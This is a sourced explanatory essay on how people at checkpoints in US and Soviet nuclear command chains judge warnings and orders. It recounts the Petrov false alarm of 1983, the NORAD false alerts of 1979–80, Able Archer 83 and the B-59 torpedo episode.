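# Human checkpoints in nuclear command chains and what automation does to them

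## Who stands between a warning and a nuclear launch?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its weapons. In the United States, it comprises an estimated 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). They all support the president, who has sole authority to order nuclear use and needs nobody's consent to exercise it.

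The retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the launch decision as the end of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems, though arguments about nuclear risk tend to focus on the president. Radar crews, warning officers, the staff who draft messages, and launch crews all work along the way. Some of them occupy checkpoints, which are points in the chain below the leader where people can question, delay, reinterpret or refuse what they receive. Armed forces are now automating parts of this work, and the effect depends on how much power the people at each post had to begin with.

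### The American chain

The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. Planners built the American system for the first kind, a surprise missile attack, so the chain is easiest to follow in that case. Knight-Boyle (2025) describes it in detail in *All the King's Weapons*, using interviews with C. Robert Kehler, a former head of the US nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff planner.

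Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket motor almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass them to three headquarters: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Some minutes later, radars at five sites from Greenland to California should detect the missiles themselves. The system uses both kinds of sensor because they rely on different physics. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the two senators' colleagues, explains that various things in the atmosphere or on the ground can resemble a rocket motor in infrared. Radar detects solid objects in flight instead of heat.

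Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, state without qualification that an American alert requires at least two independent sensor systems. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985), an account from inside the Air Force, gave much the same rule but made an exception for early, substantial evidence from a single source. If that exception still applies, someone has to judge whether the evidence is substantial.

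The first people to handle the warning are junior. The radar crew at Beale Air Force Base in California has 60 seconds from first detection to send its analysis up the chain of command. In the U.S. Air Force's 2011 *Demonstration of a mock missile detection sequence*, the crew commander is a second lieutenant. She cannot hold the data back, because the sensors transmit automatically, but she can say how much she trusts it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, operators of this type of radar include their own confidence in a report when they send it. Recipients treat a track marked as doubtful differently from one marked as certain.

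Her analysis goes to a warning centre, where officers judge whether sensor data show a real attack and report upwards. The main American centre is in Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where personnel from several US services and from Canada keep watch round the clock (U.S. Space Force, *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet*, 2022). A separate crew at the mountain, generally under a lieutenant, looks after the network that carries the data, and its operators can change the network on their own judgement (U.S. Space Force, *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*). In the 1985 account, NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites and then tells everyone on the line whether the launch threatens North America. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives three minutes as the limit for a preliminary verdict. Blair was a missile launch officer who became a leading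 critic of fast-launch postures, and much of what outsiders know about both countries' procedures comes from him.

A series of conference calls follows. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels, whose names date from 1980. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the main command posts and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat was present. If he thought one was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference added the president. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 display conferences for routine reasons and 78 because a detection might have been threatening. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, which brought the average over the eighteen months to about seven calls a day. Four events reached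 the second level in that period, and no event had ever reached the third.

So the ordinary work of these officers was deciding that something was not an attack. They could also check one another to some extent. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar sent data directly to all four command posts, and NORAD sent the other three its own analysis, so a duty officer in Nebraska or at the Pentagon could notice if the analysis didn't match the data.

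Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the process still works from the bottom up, with progressively more senior people joining until, if necessary, the president does. In a massive surprise attack, though, the STRATCOM commander or the duty director at the Pentagon centre would probably bring the president in immediately. Blair thinks the lower posts have also lost some of their power to stop a doubtful warning before it reaches the president. He says STRATCOM now runs a second notification channel beside NORAD's and tries to give notice early, sometimes before a missile has been launched. As a result, he says, presidents have been told of ambiguous threats on multiple occasions, whereas none of the Cold War's close calls reached a president. He cites no document for these claims.

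The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president on the strike options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase. The briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, so its wording matters too. Blair calls the effect "jamming" the president, and he quotes Lee Butler, who once held the equivalent command, on a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Advisers on the call can argue, but Blair reports that in exercises and in real missile events over the previous decade, sometimes none of them joined in time. The defence secretary does not confirm the order or have to agree to it. Once the president has decided, the military advisers must transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

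To give the order, the president proves his identity by reading a code from a card. The Pentagon centre checks the code and composes an emergency action message, which carries the nuclear order to the crews in coded form. Knight-Boyle puts the message at about 150 characters, enough for the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The message goes straight to submarines, bombers and underground missile posts. The crews open a safe and compare the authentication codes with their own. If the codes match, they fire. On a submarine this reportedly takes four officers, including the captain, and Blair adds that a submarine that received the message without any earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it. A missile crew has two officers, and a launch needs the votes of only two crews in five, so one crew cannot prevent it by refusing.

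### The Soviet and Russian chain

Much less is public about Moscow's arrangements. The main open description is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on Russian forces. According to its endnotes, it is based on a few unclassified reports, above all a 1995 book by Blair. The chapter describes the command system of the late Soviet period and the 1990s. In December 2014, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, a new national defence centre with its own control centre for the nuclear forces replaced the General Staff's old command post.

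The chain has more levels than the American one. A warning begins at the command centre of the early-warning system, where Stanislav Petrov was on duty during the false alarm of 1983. The centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the central command posts of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, the military's highest headquarters. Duty officers at both posts judge its credibility against their other information, including satellite imagery. Above a certain number of attack indications, however, the signal may pass to the top automatically, so warnings of the largest apparent attacks could bypass the human check.

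The highest officers see the scale of the attack and the likely impact areas on their own terminals. A separate communications system, Kazbek, connects the supreme commander (today the Russian president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. On the advice of the other two, the supreme commander can issue a preliminary command, which readies the forces and connects the links that a later launch order would pass through. The preliminary command does not launch any weapons, but without it the launch order probably cannot be sent. The American launch order has no such preliminary step, so a president on the emergency call chooses between ordering a strike and waiting.

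The supreme commander also could not send a launch order without a "missile attack" signal confirmed by radar. Where satellites did not cover the launch site, radar data alone was enough, under somewhat stricter criteria. In a Soviet or Russian first strike, there would be no incoming missiles to detect, so officers at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on orders from the supreme commander and the defence minister. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* interprets this as a way for the military leadership to prevent a first strike that the supreme commander alone has decided on. The American chain has no equivalent, so a president's order is valid whether or not NORAD has detected anything.

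From the General Staff's post the order travels with its codes down the chain of command, and over many backup channels, to the launchers.

### Veto and discretion

A formal veto is a right or device that lets someone other than the leader block an order. The manual signal is close to a formal veto. The American chain has none, although military law requires everyone in it to refuse an illegal order. Its members do have informal discretion, which is the room their jobs leave them to doubt, to choose what to emphasize, and to delay.

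People in the chain judge whether a warning is true as it goes up, but they check only whether an order is authentic as it comes down. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* argues that the system as a whole has the same flaw, with procedures to verify that the military carries out an order properly but few to certify that the order is justified. An underground launch crew has the codes but no context for the order. The two-person rule forbids anyone to handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone, so each crew member has the physical power to refuse to take part. But the rule is meant to stop a rogue crew member, not to have the second officer judge whether a launch is justified.

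Kehler thinks the real check is higher up, with the senior officers at the command centre and the STRATCOM commander, who can see the warning data. He told Knight-Boyle that such an officer, given a launch order out of nowhere, should first respond "we need more information", and he found it implausible that they would simply comply. Blair was unconvinced, because the order normally goes from the Pentagon directly to the crews, STRATCOM receives it at the same moment they do, and a countermanding message would almost certainly arrive too late. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Kehler is describing the conversation before the message goes out and Blair the minutes after. On both accounts, much depends on the Pentagon duty team, whose ranking officer, Blair notes, is normally a colonel. Nobody knows what that colonel would do, because no president has ever sent a launch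 order down this chain.

Accounts also differ on how much freedom the warning officers have. Blair calls the reaction to an apparent attack the rote enactment of a script, driven by checklists at every level. Hart and Goldwater were more impressed by the officers' judgement, but they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario and questioned whether the training struck the right balance between following the checklist and thinking for themselves.

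### Always and never

A nuclear command chain must ensure that the weapons always work when the leader orders their use, or they deter nobody, and that they never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because almost anything that helps meet one demand makes the other harder to meet. For example, an officer who can block a launch during a false alarm can also block one during a real attack, and a crew allowed to question an order may still be questioning it when the enemy's missiles arrive.

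Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a warhead from arming until someone supplies a code from elsewhere. The United States has used them since the 1960s, as Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, and Blair dates the locking devices on the strategic forces to 1970 for bombers, 1977 for silo missiles and 1997 for submarines. The locks guard against unauthorized use, but they would also make surviving weapons useless if an attack destroyed every post that held the codes. The military therefore keeps codes at alternate command centres and on a command aircraft, though each extra holder slightly weakens the protection. A 1990s paper in the record of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States relays a CIA warning that the Russian General Staff's unlock codes might be fairly widely distributed among alternative command centres, and that some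 submarine crews might be able to launch without them.

Predelegation, which gives a commander authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, serves the "always" requirement. President Eisenhower first granted it in 1956 for air defence against bombers over US territory, and by 1959 he had extended it to major attacks in which there was no time or no means to reach him. In January 1961 the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders of the period also called for an automatic full strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, until President Johnson revised them in 1968. The last formal predelegation apparently ended in 1992. As Kehler summarises it in Knight-Boyle,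 the risks came to outweigh the benefits, though better warning and communications also made the practice easier to give up.

The Soviet Union addressed the same problem by letting a command centre launch with its own codes if it had lost contact with the supreme commander, sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the commander had given permission beforehand. If the ordinary links had failed, Perimeter, a system of rockets that broadcast the launch order in flight, would carry the message.

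Launch on warning, which means firing after an attack is detected but before any warhead has landed, puts the most strain on the people in the chain. Its rationale is that missiles in silos cannot move out of the way of an attack. The leader must act on what the warning officers say, because no explosion has yet confirmed it. Dumbacher stresses that US policy does not require launch on warning and that a president may ride out an attack and retaliate with what survives. Blair replies that the military has always found riding out an attack unacceptable in practice. Weaver argues that launch on warning matters only in a large surprise attack, when few submarines are at sea and no bombers are on alert, since in a crisis the military would already have readied more forces that could survive. If so, the pressure to fire quickly is greatest when a warning comes outside a crisis, which is also when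 a duty officer has most reason to think the warning is false.

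## What did warning officers do when the alarm was false?

The best-known false alarm came at a tense time. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders had worried for at least two years that the United States might be preparing a first strike. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from Montana. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether he believed the report.

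Almost all the detail about that night comes from Petrov. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret until the 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, a general who had commanded its missile defences, mentioned it in his memoirs. Chatham House's reconstruction relies mainly on interviews Petrov gave afterwards. He was recalling a few frightening minutes from years earlier, and the published versions differ on important points.

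### The night of 26 September 1983

Petrov, then 44, commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow for the Oko early-warning satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's software. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Petrov took regular shifts to keep up with the system, and he was covering this one for a sick colleague.

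A siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the report as highly reliable. It then reported four more launches, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov told the journalist David Hoffman that he and his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock.

By then the warning had probably reached the General Staff. Hoffman's account in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) says the computer had alerted the General Staff automatically, and Russia Matters reports the same. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, call this only possible. They infer it from Petrov's recollection that General Staff officers were phoning him for more information. If the alert was automatic, Petrov could not have hidden the reported launches from his superiors and could only tell them what he thought the signals were.

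He decided less than five minutes after the siren that it was a false alarm, and told them so. He later admitted that he had put the odds at 50/50.

Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles from a single base. His briefings had always described an American attack as massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with so few. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, later judged that the system could detect a massive attack but was not dependable for individual launches, which suggests that a report of five missiles deserved less trust than a report of five hundred. Petrov also found the reliability rating too good. According to Chatham House, he believed that the system could not technically reach its highest grade in that night's conditions. His staff tried to confirm the launches visually, but the weather was too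 poor.

Most accounts add that the ground radars had detected nothing, but Petrov can't have learned much from that in time. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites about 30, so the radars would also have detected nothing five minutes into a real attack. At that point Petrov had a theory about how Americans would fight and a close knowledge of a new and unreliable system. The theory was the weaker of the two, since an attacker might send a few missiles ahead to destroy command posts.

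Petrov's technical knowledge was unusual for the post. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. He described the others as professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he thought any of them would have reported an attack. This is one man's opinion of his colleagues, but Blair, who met Petrov, also thought he had escaped the kind of training that teaches officers to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

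Investigators traced the alarm to one satellite, Cosmos 1382. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and in line with the sun and the American missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base. High clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox they could have reflected it straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked like rocket exhaust. The designers had chosen a grazing view of the missile fields to keep reflected sunlight out. Forden and colleagues call their explanation a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

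Votintsev praised Petrov at first. Then the investigators pressed him on why he had not recorded events as they happened, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat. If the army had decorated him, he said in 2004, "someone would have had to take the rap", especially the eminent scientists who had built the system.

### How close the alarm came to a launch

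Petrov called his superiors during the false alarm, and nobody at Serpukhov-15 could order a strike. Headlines later called him the man who saved the world. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the popular version, in which his job was to alert his superiors for an immediate counter-strike and he prevented a war by not notifying them.

Podvig, who has studied the Soviet and Russian forces for decades, rejects the idea that one officer's decision prevented a war. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. At least three higher posts would have assessed the warning after Petrov: the command centres of the early-warning force, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Even if all of them had believed it, Podvig argues, the most drastic likely step was a preliminary command, which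 does not launch missiles by itself. The leadership would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Podvig has not always sounded so sure. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and the launch arrangements of the time unclear. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also describes a Soviet procedure that leaves more room for an early launch than Podvig now does, because it allows a launch order once radar has confirmed an attack, before anything has exploded. But an alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would have failed that test too, because radar should have detected any real missiles within about 15 minutes, and there were none to detect.

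It is harder to say how Petrov's superiors would have read the warning in the meantime, and little is public about what they thought that night. Chatham House argues that fear of an American attack made the alarm more believable in 1983 than it would have been in calmer years. By contrast, according to Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, the historian Simon Miles suggests that Soviet officers may have been slow to trust their warning system because they thought a nuclear attack politically unlikely.

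Petrov still mattered, though less than the headlines suggest. He rejected a bad warning at the first human post it reached, while there was time to spare. If he had confirmed it, the officers above him would have had to overrule a colleague as well as a computer, with less time to decide, and a preliminary command might have moved the forces a step closer to launch. Podvig credits him with "courage and guts" because the Soviet military was very proud of its computerised warning system.

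### A test scenario and a faulty chip

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are much better documented. The records include secret memos from the days and weeks that followed, NORAD's own timelines and a Senate inquiry.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts it at 1,400 missiles. They belonged to a test scenario. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the declassified papers gave Burr (2012), in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a stranger story: software that simulated an attack had crossed from a test into the live display, and nobody could explain how. After four months of work, Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person,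 a computer or both had caused it. (The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 also began with a drill.)

NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the alert procedures. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded defence secretary Harold Brown's account of what happened next. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed details that could not be true of a real mass attack, and inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD at about the same time. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none of them, and the satellites had detected no launches. In Brown's account, the officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the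 first test data until NORAD was confident that the attack was false.

In that time, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no US nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown was writing to Carter in secret within two weeks of the event, so he is probably the more reliable source on what commanders ordered. The crews may still have received the warning and prepared in case an order came.

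The alarm may also have come within a minute of reaching the president. Burr quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who heard the story from Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom, then Brzezinski's military assistant, woke him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski had already decided that the United States must hit back. He was about to phone Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Burr places the call in November 1979 and Kimball in June 1980, so the details are uncertain. If Gates had the substance right, the most senior person awake had accepted the warning until a subordinate called with the correction.

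The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to test the lines, in the same format as a real attack report but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. On 28 May the fault put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen and 9,000 on the screen of the alternate command post in Maryland, but only for about six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. Brown explained to Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that NORAD's own display took its data by another route, so the false numbers never appeared there. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

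Early on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC phoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes of the first display, SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines, as his instructions required on any indication of attack. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and a little later 220 that had supposedly already landed.

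According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The alarm still lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the second of the three levels, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level set off preparations that raised readiness, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), puts the take-off two minutes before NORAD's formal assessment, while Hart and Goldwater put it afterwards.

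Three days later, NORAD set up its computers as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and the new software meant to catch the error did not stop it. SAC's crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. According to Budura, the Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off on either day.

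Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machines had failed, the people had judged correctly, and the country had not been close to nuclear war. Brown was also confident in the human safeguards, but he told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He worried too that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. According to Burr's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. Sagan argues that the same faults might have led more nervous officers to launch the bombers during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test, and that officials who blame a cheap chip avoid asking how they designed the system. The filler message supports the second point, because its designers had chosen a format in which one wrong digit looked like an attack.

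### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs that Soviet forces were raising their alert, and he advised his commander against raising the American alert to match. The danger was more that each side would respond to the other's precautions than that a machine had reported a false attack. Perroots later said that he had not known how far the Soviet measures went, and that he was unsure whether he would have given the same advice if he had.

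When he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in January 1989, he claimed that the two sides had narrowly avoided war. A presidential advisory board reported the next year that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a surprise attack, though it found it hard to gauge how worried they were during the exercise.

Several historians doubt that there was a war scare. Torigian's review of Miles's article *The War Scare That Wasn't* lists Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny among those who had already concluded that Moscow never thought an attack was imminent. Miles adds evidence from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet archives. Much of the case for a scare is based on RYaN, a Soviet-led intelligence programme that looked for signs of a coming nuclear attack. Miles found that RYaN was still in research and development in 1983 and that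 officials did not take it seriously. NATO also held similar exercises every year, so Warsaw Pact observers knew roughly what to expect.

The National Security Archive (2013) objects that the 1983 exercise was not simply routine because it had at least four new components. The Soviets could have noticed these changes, but Miles's documents are better evidence of how they interpreted them. The claim that Perroots prevented a war therefore has little support. His advice against a matching alert was still sound, because such an alert would have frightened the Soviets more if they were already frightened and would have been unnecessary if they weren't.

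### What the officers had to go on

Petrov, the American duty officers and Perroots worked in different posts, but each had a second source of information, some idea of how the first could be wrong, and someone to tell. The American officers had the best second source during the NORAD alarms. Their boards normally showed sensor readings alongside the computer's missile counts, and Brown thought the officers were suspicious from the beginning because those readings were missing. Perroots knew that NATO was running an exercise, which could explain why Soviet forces were becoming more active. Petrov had the least information, since his radars could not yet confirm or contradict the satellites.

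A warning is harder to dismiss when the sensor itself is mistaken. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that one of three West Coast radars had reported, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. He was on the conference call at four that morning. The officers at the Pentagon considered a higher-level call to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

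Hart and Goldwater count this among the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. The other three followed the November test scenario, the 3 June chip failure and a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles on 15 March 1980, one of which seemed to threaten an unusual area. Officers had about seven display conferences a day, nearly all of them routine, so they had a lot of practice with sensors that had picked up something harmless. They knew much less about false data from their own computers and communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that such errors happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

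Knowing about a fault also helps only if the rules let an officer act on it. SAC had three days' notice that the displays could be wrong, but its crews still started their engines on 6 June. Afterwards, the military required SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds under most conditions. According to Budura, SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning of an attack or the direct sensor feeds showed one. NORAD also got a display of what it was sending out, and the command posts kept special voice lines open to identify false displays quickly.

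Those lines were useful because the person at the other end worked for a different command and had different data. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the commander who decides whether the country is under attack separate from the one who responds. Everyone they asked agreed, although they found that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

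## Did Vasily Arkhipov stop a nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59?

The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 could not settle a false alarm by phoning another command post, as the American duty officers of 1979 and 1980 could. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft had cornered the submarine south-west of Bermuda. One of its torpedoes carried a nuclear warhead of 10 to 15 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In the popular story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it, and a single officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused consent.

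American records document the chase well, but everything known about the torpedo order comes from Soviet submariners who began to speak publicly more than thirty years later. They disagree about when Savitsky gave the order and what stopped him.

### The chase

The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines already on their way to a new base on the island. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) reconstructs their voyage from US ships' logs and two books of participants' recollections. Shortly before sailing, each boat took on one nuclear torpedo and a special officer to accompany it. The American commanders at the scene did not know about the torpedoes.

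Under water the submarines ran on batteries, which they recharged with diesel engines that needed air. Their cooling and ventilation barely worked in the tropics. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, an October 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov put the temperature at about 50°C in most compartments and up to 65°C near the engines, with carbon dioxide at several times the permitted level. Men fainted on watch. Dubivko, the captain of a sister boat, recalled in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that the water ration there was 250 grams a day.

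Moscow sent messages at a fixed hour, which fell in daylight off Cuba, and a submarine had to rise to periscope depth to receive them. The messages contained little news, so the crews listened to American radio stations. Dubivko learned from these broadcasts about the blockade and Kennedy's warning of a possible thermonuclear war. Arkhipov said the crews knew the situation was tense but learned only back at base that it had been on the verge of war.

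A patrol aircraft spotted B-59 on the surface on 25 October. Early on the 27th, aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* found it again, and for much of that day planes, helicopters and three destroyers dropped small explosive charges around it as signals. Under a procedure Washington had sent to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, four or five harmless explosions meant that a submarine should surface and head east. The Soviet captains have said in interviews that they never received the notice, according to the National Security Archive (2012), but Drent writes that Moscow did relay it and that Savitsky had it.

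Even a captain who knew the procedure might have doubted that these explosions were harmless. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, said in 2002 that his crew resented having to use practice charges. In a Guardian article's retelling, reposted by the National Security Archive (2022), they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the grenades had sunk close to the submarine's hull.

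B-59 came up after dark with its batteries nearly flat. Five destroyers soon surrounded it while aircraft photographed it and shone bright lights on it. When asked for the submarine's name, the crew signalled "Korabl X" ("Ship X"). Two days later, with its batteries recharged, B-59 dived without warning and got away.

### What the submariners said

Five men's accounts matter most, and only Arkhipov was on the bridge with Savitsky.

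| Witness | Post | Date of account | Where he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Head of B-59's radio intercept team | 1995, fuller in 2002 | Aboard, not on the bridge |
| Vasily Arkhipov | Chief of staff of the submarine brigade | 1997 | On B-59's bridge |
| Ryurik Ketov | Captain of the submarine B-4 | 2012 | On his own boat |
| Anatoly Leonenko | Commander of a torpedo unit on B-59 | Later than Orlov's, by 2021 | Aboard, not on the bridge |
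| Viktor Mikhailov | Navigator of B-59 | Later than Orlov's, by 2021 | Aboard, not on the bridge |

Orlov told his story to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, and the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* gives it in English. In his account, the crisis happened under water. After about four hours of explosions, which felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer, there was a much stronger blast. Savitsky, who was exhausted and had failed to reach the General Staff, lost his temper. He sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, and then, "We will die, but we will sink them all". But he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

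That is all Orlov says about Arkhipov's part. He doesn't report what Arkhipov told the captain, or even that the two men disagreed. The scene in which one officer holds out against two others is a later addition.

Arkhipov's own account starts where Orlov's ends, with the submarine on the surface. He said aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the bridge and fired more than 300 shells, and that the first plane's searchlights were so strong that Savitsky, the captain, could neither see nor give orders. When Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or beside it. "That is war," he said. He didn't mention an order to prepare a nuclear torpedo or claim to have calmed anyone.

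Ketov described this hypothetical as something that had happened. He told Svetlana Savranskaya, director of Russian programmes at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, that Savitsky, the captain, really had panicked. In the version published by the National Security Archive (2022), he called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down from the bridge. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not on B-59, so he must have heard this from someone else.

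Serhii Plokhy's 2021 history *Nuclear Folly* draws on Leonenko and Mikhailov. According to Peace News's summary, both men say that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the boat was submerged and then changed his mind, much as Orlov had said. Plokhy's account adds a second, more dangerous order, given while the boat was on the surface. A patrol plane flew over with its searchlight on, firing tracer bullets, and Savitsky scrambled below and had the torpedo readied against the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer, climbing down after him with a searchlight, got stuck in the hatch. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw *Cony* flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour and shouted down to stop.

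In *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, Plokhy attributes the outcome to "dumb luck", because the jammed searchlight gave Arkhipov time to see the apology. But the two accounts of what happened in the hatch differ. In Ketov's, the signals officer kept the captain from going below to pass on his order. In the version based on Leonenko, the captain was already below and had given the order, so the man in the hatch delayed Arkhipov, if he delayed anyone. The story probably has some basis, but the witnesses can't all be right about the effect of the delay.

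### How much of this to believe

Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, is unconvinced. "It's all oral history," he said in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024). He had hoped that documents the Russian Defence Ministry declassified in 2022 would shed light on Arkhipov. He found nothing about him in them, though he added that this proves nothing in itself. The absence is also weak evidence because the release, as the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes it, consists of some thirty documents that deal mainly with sending missiles and troops to Cuba. The records of the submarine operation, code-named Kama, are still secret.

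A document from closer to the event is the report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 for a briefing in Moscow. Arkhipov probably wrote the text. In it, the commanders complain at length about the American pursuit but do not mention any incident aboard B-59. The National Security Archive infers that they had agreed to keep the matter quiet. They had a motive, since a captain who had readied a nuclear weapon without orders could expect trouble. But the report would also mention no incident if none had happened, so the omission isn't evidence for either account.

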